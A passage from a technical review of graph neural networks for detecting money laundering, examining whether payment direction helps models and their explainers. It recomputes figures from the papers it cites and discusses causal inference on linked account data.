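The size of the entry, ½, shows that a link exists, and its angle shows which way the money went. The setting *q* controls how much direction counts. At *q* = 0, both entries are ½, so the graph is treated as undirected. At *q* = 0.25, they are *i*/2 and −*i*/2, so paying and being paid have opposite signs. A fan-in and a fan-out of the same size have identical eigenvalues, but their eigenvectors show whether the central account is paying or receiving.

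Tuning *q* gives a rough test of whether direction helps. For classifying papers in Cora-ML and CiteSeer, another citation network, the best value was 0, so direction was acting as noise. For a network of influence between Telegram channels, the best value was 0.15, and accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 73.4% for a GCN. Direction also helped on the citation networks when the task was to predict links.

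Pahng and Hormoz (2024), in *Improving Graph Neural Networks by Learning Continuous Edge Directions*, object that the magnetic Laplacian blends incoming and outgoing messages. At *q* = 0.25, the pooled message depends on the difference between the payees' values and the payers', so equal amounts cancel out. Separating the two again is possible in principle but hard, because the blend differs from node to node while the network applies the same weights everywhere. Pahng and Hormoz's own matrix keeps the two directions apart by putting one in the real part and the other in the imaginary part.

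### Does symmetrization always destroy information?

Sun and colleagues give two theoretical arguments that it does harm. One uses von Neumann entropy, a measure of a graph's structural complexity, which they define as

*H* = −Tr( *L* log *L* ), with *L* = *D* − *A*

Sun and colleagues state that a directed graph always has at least as much of this entropy as its symmetrized version, but they offer no proof. For a single payment, the formula gives 0 before symmetrization and about −1.39 afterwards, and a negative number makes little sense as an amount of information. The standard definition avoids this by first scaling the matrix so that its eigenvalues add up to 1. With that scaling, and with *D* counting outgoing payments, symmetrization lowers the entropy of the three-payment fan-in from 1.10 to 0.87 but raises that of the fan-out from 0 to 0.87. The increase contradicts the claim. Sun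 and colleagues cite work on a version of the entropy designed for directed graphs, and the claim may hold there, but a more complex graph is still not necessarily more informative about fraud.

The other argument, a theorem called "directional semantic gain", is much stronger:

max MI( *Y*, *G*ₛ ) ≥ max MI( *Y*, *G*ₛᵘ )

The left side is the most information that any directed subgraph of at most *k* nodes can carry about *Y*, and the right side is the same for symmetrized subgraphs. This follows from a standard result, the data processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information about anything else. Anyone who has the directed subgraph can symmetrize it and get *G*ₛᵘ, so knowing *G*ₛ leaves at most as much uncertainty about *Y*:

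H( *Y* | *G*ₛ ) ≤ H( *Y* | *G*ₛᵘ )

Every symmetrized subgraph comes from some directed subgraph with the same nodes, so the best directed subgraph does at least as well as the best symmetrized one. The next-to-last line of the published proof reverses this inequality by mistake, but the theorem is correct.

The "≥" allows the loss to be zero, and its size depends on the data and on what *Y* stands for. In a hypothetical set of 200 accounts with three links each, 100 accounts received three payments and 100 made three. Of the receivers, 80 are illicit, compared with 20 of the senders. Without payment direction, all 200 accounts look the same and half are illicit, so the graph carries no information about the label. With direction, it carries 0.28 bits per account, out of a possible 1.

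Now let *Y* be the output of a GNN that received only the symmetrized graph. It gives every account the same score, perhaps 0.5. The arrows then carry no information about *Y*, because nothing about it is left to learn. The same holds for any GNN whose whole input is the symmetrized graph, since that graph fixes the output. (A small piece of the directed graph might still help someone guess what the rest looks like, but the model didn't use the arrows in that piece either.)

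This matters because Sun and colleagues use *Y* for the model's output when they define an explanation, but for the labels in the lead-up to the theorem. The loss concerns the true labels, so the theorem is a reason to train GNNs on directed graphs. It gives no reason to think that an explanation of a GNN already trained on a symmetrized graph is inaccurate. An explanation of such a model can correctly leave out direction.

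The theorem also covers only what information is available, not how well a model uses it. The GCN that did worse with one-way links on Cora-ML had access to a directed graph and made poor use of it. Nor is the theorem about causes. The arrow in M1 → S distinguishes a customer from a supplier, which may well help to predict who is a mule, but the shop still does not cause anyone to be one.

### What happened on graphs built to need direction

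Sun and colleagues trained one set of GCN-based models on symmetrized graphs and another on graphs prepared with what they call Laplacian normalization, citing Tong and colleagues. They ran GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on both sets of models. The experiments therefore compare two ways of weighting links.

Most of the artificial graphs were standard undirected benchmarks with planted patterns. Sun and colleagues added a new graph, DiLink, which joins two randomly generated networks with one-way or two-way edges. They scored the explanations by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the planted pattern ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

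| Dataset | GNNExplainer: symmetrized → Laplacian | PGExplainer: symmetrized → Laplacian |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 → 0.926 | 0.963 → 0.962 |
| BA-Community | 0.836 → 0.833 | 0.945 → 0.943 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 → 0.937 | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 → 0.900 | 0.907 → 0.910 |
| DiLink-Motif | 0.793 → 0.914 | 0.778 → 0.905 |
| DiLink-Base | 0.777 → 0.905 | 0.769 → 0.895 |

The gains on DiLink are large and similar for both explainers. The undirected graphs serve as a control, because the two matrices should be almost the same on them when α is small. AUC hardly changed on these graphs, apart from a rise of 0.025 for GNNExplainer on Tree-Grid, so the DiLink gains probably came from edge direction.

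But DiLink doesn't show whether the explainer improved or the model did, because preparing the graph differently means training a different GNN. If the GNN trained on the symmetrized graph could not learn the planted pattern properly, an explainer that failed to highlight the pattern may have described that GNN correctly. Sun and colleagues do not report how accurately the two sets of models classified the nodes, which would help tell these possibilities apart.

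### Mixed results on real graphs

Real graphs have no planted pattern, so Sun and colleagues used fidelity for three citation networks and two Amazon graphs. Their printed formulas differ from the usual ones. Write *p*( ) for the model's confidence in its prediction on a given graph:

| Measure | Usual formula | Formula in Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fid+ | *p*(whole graph) − *p*(graph without the subgraph) | *p*(subgraph alone) − *p*(whole graph) |
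| Fid− | *p*(whole graph) − *p*(subgraph alone) | *p*(whole graph) − *p*(graph without the subgraph) |

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) calls the usual Fid+ "fidelity". According to *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a high Fid+ means the subgraph was necessary for the prediction, and a low Fid− means it was sufficient. Sun and colleagues also treat a high Fid+ and a low Fid− as good. Under their printed formula, however, a low Fid− would favor a subgraph that the model does not need for its prediction.

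The error is probably only in the write-up. CiteSeer has six classes, so a model's confidence in its top choice is at least one in six, or 0.167, and no subgraph could raise it by more than 0.833. But the reported Fid+ values reach 0.914. If *Y* is the model's own prediction, the usual formula could have produced these values, but the printed one couldn't.

Sun and colleagues also report a characterization score, which comes from *GraphFramEx* and combines the two measures. *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024) defines it as the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−:

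score = 2 × Fid+ × (1 − Fid−) / ( Fid+ + 1 − Fid− )

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so an explanation has to do well on both to score high. In the first example of the shop and the chain, the shop edge had a Fid+ of 0.50 and a Fid− of 0.05, for a score of 0.66. The chain of transfers had 0.15 and 0.30, for a score of 0.25.

The score depends only on the two fidelities, so anyone can recompute it. The next table lists the recomputed scores for all the reported results, with the symmetrized value first and the Laplacian value second.

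| Dataset and explainer | Fid+ | Fid− | Printed score | Recomputed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GNNExplainer | 0.673 → 0.824 | 0.853 → 0.329 | 0.242 → 0.748 | 0.241 → 0.740 |
| Cora, PGExplainer | 0.291 → 0.914 | 0.567 → 0.439 | 0.384 → 0.588 | 0.348 → 0.695 |
| CiteSeer, GNNExplainer | 0.885 → 0.867 | 0.885 → 0.867 | 0.560 → 0.827 | 0.204 → 0.231 |
| CiteSeer, PGExplainer | 0.251 → 0.914 | 0.567 → 0.606 | 0.307 → 0.588 | 0.318 → 0.551 |
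| PubMed, GNNExplainer | 0.743 → 0.837 | 0.560 → 0.317 | 0.552 → 0.752 | 0.553 → 0.752 |
| PubMed, PGExplainer | 0.770 → 0.819 | 0.440 → 0.435 | 0.652 → 0.665 | 0.648 → 0.669 |
| Amazon-Computer, GNNExplainer | 0.982 → 0.989 | 0.480 → 0.426 | 0.680 → 0.727 | 0.680 → 0.726 |
| Amazon-Computer, PGExplainer | 0.468 → 0.467 | 0.227 → 0.364 | 0.539 → 0.701 | 0.583 → 0.539 |
| Amazon-Photo, GNNExplainer | 0.950 → 0.957 | 0.610 → 0.577 | 0.553 → 0.587 | 0.553 → 0.587 |
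| Amazon-Photo, PGExplainer | 0.531 → 0.531 | 0.402 → 0.448 | 0.541 → 0.716 | 0.563 → 0.541 |

Half of the 20 printed scores agree with the recomputed ones to within 0.01, but some of the others are far off. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues calculated a score for each node and averaged the scores, whereas the table uses the average fidelities. Suppose one node has a Fid+ of 1 and a 1 − Fid− of 0.2, and another has the reverse. Each node scores 0.33, so the average score is 0.33, but the average fidelities are both 0.6, which gives a score of 0.6. As long as the fidelities aren't negative, averaging node by node can lower the result but not raise it. It could therefore explain the four mismatches where the printed score is too low, such as 0.588 for PGExplainer on Cora, but not the six where it is too high.

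Copying errors are a more likely cause of some of those six. For GNNExplainer on CiteSeer, the same pair of numbers appears under Fid+ and Fid−. If the Fid+ values are right, the printed scores would need Fid− values of about 0.59 and 0.21. For PGExplainer on the Amazon graphs, the scores printed for symmetrization, 0.539 and 0.541, exactly match the scores calculated from the Laplacian fidelities, so they may be in the wrong row.

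The errors affect the conclusion. In the printed scores, Laplacian normalization does better in all ten comparisons. In the recomputed scores, it does better in eight, and PGExplainer does slightly worse with it on both Amazon graphs. The gain for GNNExplainer on CiteSeer shrinks from 0.267 to 0.027, although that figure is only as reliable as the suspicious fidelity values used to compute it.

The largest remaining gains are on Cora, which is surprising. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, direction did not help classify papers in Cora-ML, where a symmetrized GCN beat the basic version of Tong and colleagues' method by 82.0% to 79.4%. The new weights may have improved fidelity on Cora for a reason unrelated to who cited whom, for example by making the model rely on fewer links.

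### How far this reaches into fraud

Sun and colleagues did not test the idea on transaction data. Fraud appears in their paper only in the example of the investigator tracing illicit money. The example is reasonable, since an investigator who can't tell payers from payees will struggle to trace money, but she can find out who paid whom from the bank's records. She needs the explainer to show her which payments the model relied on.

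A better test would train one direction-aware GNN on payments, then keep it fixed. One explainer could use the direction of each payment, while another would have to treat both directions of a link alike. Any difference between them would then come from the explanations, not the model. No other group seems to have published such a test or repeated the DiLink experiments.

Sun and colleagues do not define "true causal dependencies" or measure anything by that name. AUC measures overlap with a planted pattern. Fidelity comes closer, but it concerns causes of the model's prediction. The two sets of scores also describe two different sets of models. If a direction-aware GNN relied on purchases at S, an explainer could score high on fidelity by highlighting M1 → S in the correct direction.

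## Does keeping the direction of payments reveal causes?

In the bank's records, M1 → M2 means that money moved from account M1 to account M2. In a causal diagram, the same arrow would mean that changing something about M1 would change something about M2. The direction of a payment need not match the direction of causation.

Suppose M1 and M2 are both mules. M1 may have talked M2 into joining, in which case the influence went in the same direction as the payment. M2 may have needed somebody to feed the account and recruited M1, in which case it went in the opposite direction. Or H may have recruited them separately, as in the original example, and told M1 to pay M2. The payment looks the same in all three cases, but they differ in what would have happened if one of the mules had stayed out.

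| What happened | If M1 had stayed out | If M2 had stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| M1 recruited M2 | M2 would have stayed out too | M1 would still have taken part |
| M2 recruited M1 | M2 would still have taken part | M1 would have stayed out too |
| H recruited both | M2 would still have taken part | M1 would still have taken part |

A GNN that keeps direction knows which account paid, but that doesn't tell it which row is true.

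### Why linked accounts are often both fraudulent

Social scientists have the same problem with friends who behave alike. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates it with the question of whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. You might jump because your friend's example inspired you, which is contagion. You might be friends because you both enjoy thrills, which is homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Or the bridge might be collapsing under both of you, which is a common external cause. Stopping your friend from jumping would stop you only if there was contagion.

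All of these are plausible for mules. Former mules in the Home Office study described being approached by friends and partners, so M1 could well have recruited M2. But they might also know each other because both are short of money, and each might have accepted a separate offer. H could be making offers to everyone who comes to the shop.

Homophily alone can make fraud look contagious. Suppose half of a bank's customers are short of money. Of these, 10% become mules, and nobody else does. Customers in the same financial position are four times as likely to pay each other as customers in different positions, and no customer influences another. If we pick two customers at random, each has a 5% chance of being a mule, whether or not the other is one. But 80% of pairs linked by a payment are in the same financial position, so a customer linked to a mule has an 8% chance of being a mule, compared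 with 4.8% for a customer linked to a non-mule.

The payment here is a collider, meaning something that two other things both cause. Looking only at cases where a collider has a particular value can make its causes correlated. The full path in the example is

M1's muling ← M1's finances → payment ← M2's finances → M2's muling

Shalizi and Thomas proved that if the traits behind both the ties and the behaviour are hidden, observational data cannot identify the effect of contagion without further assumptions. Controlling for each person's earlier behaviour does not solve the problem, and neither does assuming that all the relationships between variables are linear. Researchers would have to measure either the traits that affect behaviour or the traits that affect who forms ties with whom.

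The order of events doesn't reveal causes either. Suppose M1 and M2 lose their jobs in the same month and become friends at the job centre. M1's savings run out in March and M2's in May, and each then answers an advertisement for easy money. It looks as if M1 led M2 into muling. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, gives a similar example of two injured runners who become friends and gain weight at different speeds. She adds that the effect itself needs careful definition when people have several contacts. The question of what M2 would have done if M1 had not been a mule has no single answer until we specify what M2's other contacts did.

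Linked accounts also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Ogburn gives the effective size of a sample of *n* people as

*n* / ( 1 + *b*/*σ*² )

where *σ*² is the variance of one person's outcome, and *b* is the sum of a person's covariances with everyone else, averaged over the sample. If 1,000 accounts form groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, *b*/*σ*² is 4 × 0.5 = 2. For estimating an average, the 1,000 accounts are then worth only about 333 independent ones.

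### An earlier attempt to use arrows

Researchers have already tried to detect influence from the direction of ties. In a 2007 study of obesity, Christakis and Fowler used friendships that only one person had reported. Suppose Pat names Lee as a friend, but Lee doesn't name Pat. They argued that any similarity between the two is the same in both directions, so if Lee's weight predicts Pat's later weight better than Pat's predicts Lee's, Lee must be influencing Pat. One could easily make the same argument about payers and payees.

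Shalizi and Thomas tested whether the direction of friendship ties reveals influence, using simulated networks with no influence. Each of 400 people had a hidden trait between 0 and 1. People with similar traits were more likely to know each other, and each person named one acquaintance as a friend, with a preference for those near the middle of the range. Everyone's outcome then changed at a rate that depended only on their own trait. A regression estimated how strongly people's outcomes followed those of the friend they had named, and how strongly they followed those of people who had named them. With no influence, the estimate for named friends should have been the larger one in about half of the 5,000 runs, but it was larger in about 77%.

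The test failed because the people named differed systematically from those who named them, and because the relationship between the trait and the outcome varied across the trait's range. Payers and payees in a laundering scheme probably differ systematically too. For example, an account that collects money from 20 mules is unlikely to have the same kind of owner as the accounts that pay it.

Shalizi and Thomas suggest splitting the network into random halves many times and testing whether the past behaviour of one half predicts the later behaviour of the other. This ignores who is linked to whom, so it doesn't select on the collider, but they warn that it may have very little power to detect anything. They also mention a 2008 study by Elwert and Christakis, which compared a person's possible influencer with someone equally similar to that person who could not have influenced them. A bank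 could look for such comparisons, but it would have to know that both people were equally similar to the person being studied.

Contagion can also make a trait look like a cause when it isn't one. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas gave people a fixed trait and a choice made by coin flip, then let them copy their neighbours' choices. Neighbours tended to share the trait, so after 3,000 updates one choice had become associated with one trait. In one run, the association appeared and later reversed. Similarly, if muling spreads between friends, and friends shop in the same places, purchases at S could predict muling even if H had never been there.

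### Causal models for linked data

Most methods for finding causes in data assume that each case is independent of the others, which is clearly wrong for accounts that pay each other. Relational causal models drop this assumption. *Reasoning about Independence in Probabilistic Models of Relational Data* (Maier, Marazopoulou and Jensen, 2013) sets out the main concepts. The table illustrates them with an invented case in which two mules, Ann and Ben, pay into collector accounts that belong to a gang.

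| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The types of thing, their attributes and their possible connections | Mules have a reliability, collectors a take and gangs an income. Mules pay collectors, and gangs own them |
| Skeleton | The actual things and connections | Ann pays collector 1, Ben pays collectors 1 and 2, and one gang owns both |
| Relational variable | An attribute at the end of a path of connections | Starting from Ann: the take of every collector she pays |
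| Relational dependency | A rule that one relational variable affects another | The reliability of the mules who pay a collector affects its take |
| Ground graph | A causal diagram with a node for each attribute of each actual thing | Both mules' reliability points to collector 1's take, but only Ben's points to collector 2's |
| Abstract ground graph | A summary of the dependencies possible in any ground graph, from one type's point of view | For any mule: her reliability, her collectors' takes, her fellow mules' reliability and so on |

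When cases are independent, one small causal diagram is enough because it is the same for every case. A relational model is more like a template, because its ground graph depends on who is connected to whom. This difference between the two can lead to wrong conclusions.

### Where the usual rules go wrong

D-separation is a set of rules for working out from a causal diagram which variables are independent once we know certain others. Suppose reliable mules raise a collector's take, and a higher take raises the gang's income:

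reliability → take → income

In an ordinary diagram, knowing the take would make reliability and income independent, because reliability affects income only through the take.

We can apply this to Ann. She and Ben each have an independent 50% chance of being reliable. Collector 1 has a high take if at least one of them is reliable, and collector 2 has a high take if Ben is. The gang earns one unit for each collector with a high take.

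Suppose we learn that collector 1, the only one Ann pays, has a high take. If Ann is reliable, Ben may or may not be, so the gang's expected income is 1.5. If Ann is unreliable, Ben must be reliable, so the income is 2. Ann's reliability therefore still carries information about the gang's income, even though we know her collector's take. The usual rules gave the wrong answer because they missed the path through Ben:

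Ann's reliability → collector 1's take ← Ben's reliability → collector 2's take → income

Collector 1's take is a collider, and learning its value opened this path. To close it again, we would also need to know Ben's reliability or collector 2's take.

The original example has the same structure, with employees, products and business units. Maier and colleagues found that only 25% of the pairs of variables in it could be described by looking directly at the model, and that ordinary d-separation gave the wrong answer for 75% of those. They instead apply d-separation to the abstract ground graph, which contains paths like the one through Ben.

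### How links can show which way a cause runs

The same structure can also help show which way a cause runs. Suppose we know only that reliable mules tend to pay into collectors with a high take. Reliable mules may raise the take, or a high take may let the gang pay its mules better, which makes them more reliable. If the data were independent pairs of one mule and one collector, this correlation alone could not distinguish the two explanations. But several mules can pay the same collector, so we can compare those mules with each other.

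| | Reliability affects take | Take affects reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Two mules of the same collector | Reliability independent | Reliability correlated |
| The same, once we know the collector's take | Reliability correlated | Reliability independent |

The take is a collider if the mules affect it, and a common cause if it affects the mules. This is the relational bivariate orientation rule. *A Sound and Complete Algorithm for Learning Causal Models from Relational Data* (Maier, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2013) introduced it with an example about actors' popularity and the success of their films.

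The answer depends on the pattern of correlations among mules who share a collector, not on the direction of payment, which is from mule to collector in both columns. An analyst could apply the rule even if the records showed only which mules dealt with which collectors.

The rule is part of an algorithm called relational causal discovery (RCD). Maier and colleagues proved that RCD finds every causal direction that independence tests can establish, provided its assumptions hold. They also ran it on randomly generated models, using a program that always determined independence correctly in place of statistical tests. RCD made no mistakes about direction and found 56% to 94% of the true directed dependencies, depending on the model. Real tests on a limited number of accounts would make errors.

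### What the rule has to assume

The most important assumption is that no common cause is missing. Suppose each mule has a handler. A good handler makes the mule reliable and also persuades victims to pay the collector directly, which raises the collector's take. The mule's own reliability has no effect on the take. If different mules have unrelated handlers, their reliability is independent, but it becomes correlated once we know the take. This is the pattern in the left-hand column of the table, so the rule would lead us to conclude that reliability affects the take, when training the mules to be more reliable would not change it.

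*Relational Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (Piras, Negro and colleagues, 2025) gives a different counterexample, in which people react to posts on a social network and how often each person reacts to a post is hidden. RCD then fails to find that a user's type affects their activity and sentiment, even with perfect independence tests. The paper's own algorithm, RelFCI, can show a hidden common cause with a two-headed arrow, and it leaves the end of an arrow undecided if the data fit more than one answer.

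RelFCI could include the handler's skill as a hidden attribute of each mule. Including H is harder because Piras and colleagues assume that only attributes can be missing from the data, not entities or relationships. H is a missing person, with missing relationships to both mules.

RCD also takes the links as given and assumes that nothing in the model causes them. But H caused the payment from M1 to M2, and in the earlier example shortage of money affected who paid whom. Maier and colleagues' test on real film data shows the problem. RCD's output indicated that the number of films a cast had appeared in affected the number of films the director had made. Maier and colleagues suggest that established actors may tend to work with experienced directors. That explanation is reasonable, but it concerns who chooses to work with whom, and giving an actor more roles would not increase the number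 of films the director had made.

The theory also requires that attributes not cause each other in a loop, and it is simplest when links join different types of thing, such as mules and collectors. In a bank's network, however, any account can pay any other. Lee and Honavar (2015), in *Lifted Representation of Relational Causal Models Revisited*, set such cases aside for simplicity. They also found that the abstract ground graph, as originally defined, did not correctly summarise all ground graphs. They corrected the definition but showed that even the new version misses some independences. It may still be good enough for learning causes from data, because that requires weaker conditions.

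### Direction and detection

Direction can still help catch launderers, because a detector needs a reliable pattern, whether or not it is causal. *GRANDE* (2023), a GNN for laundering detection, uses messages in both directions and describes symmetrization as the "most ad-hoc solution".

Egressy and colleagues tested several additions to a GNN called GIN. One is reverse message passing, the extra set of messages from payee to payer. Port numbering numbers an account's counterparties in order of their first payment, so the model can detect whether three payments came from one person or from three. Ego IDs mark the account under examination, which helps the model detect when money returns to that account.

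The table shows F1 scores for illicit cases. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are illicit) and recall (the share of illicit cases that the model flags). The laundering data come from an IBM simulator, while the phishing data are real transactions on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network.

| Model | IBM laundering data | Ethereum phishing data |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | 28.7% | 26.9% |
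| With reverse messages | 46.8% | 36.9% |
| With port numbers | 54.9% | 33.0% |
| With both | 56.9% | 42.5% |
| With both and ego IDs | 57.2% | 42.9% |

Direction accounts for only part of the rise from 28.7% to 57.2%. Once the model had port numbers, reverse messages added just two points on the IBM data, which is less than the variation between runs. They added nearly ten on Ethereum, though the results there varied even more. Port numbers and reverse messages may overlap because port numbers also give information about the other side of a payment. If M1 is the seventh account that V has paid, the port number M1 receives shows that V has paid at least six others.

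The experiment also did not compare a directed graph with a symmetrized one. The original GIN already had directed payments but could use only incoming ones. The results also depended on the choice of GNN. PNA, which pools messages in several ways at once, scored 56.8% on the IBM data without any of the additions. With all of them and a further change that updates the model's description of each payment, it scored 68.2%.

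Later results are less favourable to direction. *GARG-AML Against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple score for smurfing, in which launderers split a large sum into small payments through many mules. The undirected version puts an account and all accounts two steps away in one group, and its direct counterparties in another. In a perfect scheme, each account transacts with every account in the other group and with none in its own. The score is the share of possible links that exist between the groups minus the share that exist within them, leaving out links that are certain or impossible by definition. The directed version uses three layers, and in a perfect scheme money flows only from the first to the second and from the second to the third.

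The next table gives the AUC for ranking laundering accounts above innocent ones. In the IBM rows, an account counts as laundering if more than 10% of its transactions are illicit.

| Test | Undirected | Directed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial networks, all laundering accounts | 0.721 | 0.598 |
| Artificial networks, new accounts as mules | 0.755 | 0.436 |
| Artificial networks, existing accounts as mules | 0.405 | 0.554 |
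| IBM, smaller dataset | 0.612 | 0.455 |
| IBM, smaller dataset, with boosted trees | 0.772 | 0.800 |
| IBM, larger dataset, with boosted trees | 0.807 | 0.818 |

When each score was used alone, the undirected one usually did better. The directed score did better when existing accounts served as mules, but was only slightly better than chance. Direction also helped a little in the last two rows, where a machine-learning model combined each account's score with information about its neighbours.

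Deprez and colleagues trace the problem to the mules. Suppose A sends money to E through three parallel mules, B, C and D. Starting from A, the layers are correct, and A gets a perfect directed score of 1. Starting from B, A and E are both direct counterparties. C and D are two steps away, but B cannot reach them by following payments only forwards or only backwards, so the method puts them in B's own layer. The last layer is then empty, and B scores 0 or 0.18, depending on how the method averages the layers. The undirected formula gives B a score of 1. The direction of payments does contain extra information, but the scoring rule uses it badly, which is a serious weakness because most accounts in a smurfing scheme are mules.

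Deprez and colleagues also trained GraphSAGE, another GNN, on a symmetrized version of the smaller IBM dataset. Its AUC was 0.775 with only each account's number of links as input, and 0.968 with details of each account's transactions, including separate totals for money sent and received. Those totals gave the model some information about direction, although the amounts, currencies and banks may have contributed more to the improvement.

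### What the arrows are good for

An investigator still needs the direction of payments to follow the money. Together with times and amounts, direction shows which later payments could have passed on what V lost. It also supports some causal conclusions. For example, blocking V → M1 would have protected V, whereas blocking a payment from M1 to V would have protected M1. But these conclusions about where the money went don't explain why M1 and M2 agreed to move it.

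To find that out, the bank needs evidence from outside its payment records, such as an interview that leads to H, or an experiment. For example, it could send a warning about muling to a random half of its young customers, then track the people both halves had dealt with before the warning. Homophily and H's recruiting should affect both groups of contacts equally. If the contacts of warned customers became mules less often, some influence must be passing between customers, though they might only have forwarded the warning. Direction would then be useful again, because comparing the warned customers' payers with their payees could show whether the influence tends to run with the money or against it.

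## How much of a known laundering scheme do explainers recover?

To test whether an explainer finds laundering, researchers need to know which payments belong to the scheme. Banks rarely know this, because most laundering goes undetected and each bank sees only its own customers' payments. Researchers therefore use simulations, where they can plant the schemes themselves.

### Planting a scheme

*Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) describes AMLworld, the simulator that generated the IBM data. It creates people, companies and banks that pay wages, buy supplies and collect interest. A few of the people and companies are criminals who launder income from activities such as smuggling and extortion. The simulator tracks where all the money came from, so it can label every laundering payment. If A pays B $100 of criminal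 money, B passes $50 of it to C, and C passes $25 to D, all three payments count as laundering.

Some of the laundering follows one of eight typologies, or named shapes, such as fan-in and cycle. The simulator records which payments belong to the same scheme, so explanations can be checked against these records. If a model flags one payment in a fan-in, a good explanation should include the others.

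The typology labels cover only part of the laundering. In one of the largest IBM datasets, 19,461 of the 100,604 laundering payments belonged to a typology. Criminals disguised the rest as ordinary business, such as payroll.

Even an explainer that recovered a whole laundering scheme would return a mixture of causes and correlates. Suppose M splits criminal money between a, b and c. The payment to a is laundering because of where M got the money, and it would still be laundering if M had never paid b. The two payments occur together because the same criminal arranged both. Earlier payments in a chain, however, are causes of later ones. If A had not paid B, B would have had no criminal money to pass to C.

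### The 2026 test

In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026) used the planted schemes to score explanations. Their dataset has 5,078,345 transactions among 518,573 accounts, and only 5,177 transactions (0.10%) are illicit. They removed transfers from an account to itself, trained on the earlier transactions and tested on the latest ones.

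The study compared three versions of GATv2, a graph neural network that uses attention. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a model ranks illicit payments above innocent ones. A perfect model would score 100%, and guessing would score about 0.2% on the test payments.

| | BASE | BASE-Large | IMPROVED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Messages travel | From payer to payee | From payer to payee | Both ways, with a marker for direction |
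| Updates its description of each payment | No | No | Yes |
| Port features | No | No | Yes |
| Training loss | Weighted cross-entropy | Weighted cross-entropy | Focal loss |
| AUPRC | 25.7% | 34.2% | 64.9% |
| GNNExplainer's mean overlap with the schemes | 11.5% | 14.0% | 21.4% |

For each typology, Shahbazi and colleagues picked five illicit payments from the test period. They ranked the payments around each one in three ways: by GNNExplainer's mask values, by the model's average attention weights, and at random. For the explanation, they kept as many of the highest-ranked payments as there were other payments from the scheme within reach, a number an analyst would not know.

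They measured overlap with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard = payments in both the explanation and the scheme / payments in either

Suppose the explanation and the scheme each contain ten payments and have four in common. Together they contain 16 different payments, so the Jaccard index is 4/16, or 25%, even though the explanation includes 40% of the scheme's payments.

For IMPROVED, the mean overlap was 21.4% with GNNExplainer, 10.5% with attention and 1.0% with random choice. GNNExplainer still missed most of each scheme, recovering on average about 31% of the payments within reach.

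| Typology | How the money moves | Scheme within reach | GNNExplainer | Attention | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Through a series of accounts, without returning | 53.7% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| Fan-in | From several accounts to one | 100% | 34.8% | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| Scatter-gather | From one account to several, then to a single account | 100% | 19.7% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Cycle | Through a series of accounts and back to the first | 88.0% | 18.3% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
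| Fan-out | From one account to several | 100% | 16.7% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Gather-scatter | From several accounts to one, then out to several | 100% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 1.3% |
| Stack | From one group of accounts to a second, then a third | 24.4% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Bipartite | From one group of accounts to another | None | No score | No score | No score |

Each row is based on only five payments, so small differences between rows mean little. The averages are much lower without the random walks, at 16.9% for GNNExplainer and 5.8% for attention. On gather-scatter schemes, attention scored higher than GNNExplainer for all three models.

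### Figures that contradict each other

Shahbazi and colleagues report an overlap of 10.5% for attention in their main text, which matches the average of their results for the separate typologies. Their abstract gives 1.0% for both attention and random choice, but that figure is correct only for random choice.

The stack result has a more serious problem, because Shahbazi and colleagues report a Jaccard index (4.09%) higher than the precision (3.71%), which is impossible. Precision divides the number of correct payments by the number in the explanation, while the Jaccard index divides it by the number in the explanation and the scheme combined, counting shared payments once. For fan-ins, the explanation should contain exactly as many payments as the scheme, so precision and recall should be equal, but they are reported as 49.1% and 50.8%.

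The significance test doesn't fit the stack result either. It compared GNNExplainer with random choice on 35 payments, five for each typology except bipartite, and gave a p-value of 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹. This is the smallest value possible with 35 pairs, and it occurs only if GNNExplainer beat random choice on all 35 payments. GNNExplainer must then have found at least one correct payment in each of the five stacks. With a mean recall of 4.4%, that requires the stacks to average at least 23 payments within reach. In the large IBM dataset that Altman and colleagues describe, the average stack has about 12 payments in total.

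These errors are too small to account for a score 20 times as high as chance. But the stack figure is best read as "close to zero", and the p-value is less certain than it looks.

### What the model could see

The model's receptive field limits what any explainer can recover. Suppose money travels in a cycle of 12 payments, and a three-layer model flags one of them. If messages travel both ways, the model can use the three payments before it and the three after it, which is six of the other 11. If messages travel only from payer to payee, it can use only the three before. An accurate explanation of the flag can't include payments the model couldn't use.

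More layers would extend the reach, but the neighbourhood grows quickly. The larger models sampled up to 25 neighbours of each account at the first step, 15 at the second and 10 at the third, for a total of up to 4,150 other accounts per starting account.

Shahbazi and colleagues scored explanations only against the payments within the model's reach and reported the share of reachable payments separately. This keeps the model's limits from lowering the explainer's score, but an analyst wants the whole scheme. Multiplying each typology's recall by its reachable share, and counting bipartite schemes as zero, lowers the average recovery from 31% to roughly 23%.

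None of the five payments sampled from bipartite schemes had another payment from its scheme within reach. Any payment in the scheme that shared an account with the sampled one would have been one step away, so the schemes probably consisted of separate payments between separate pairs of accounts.

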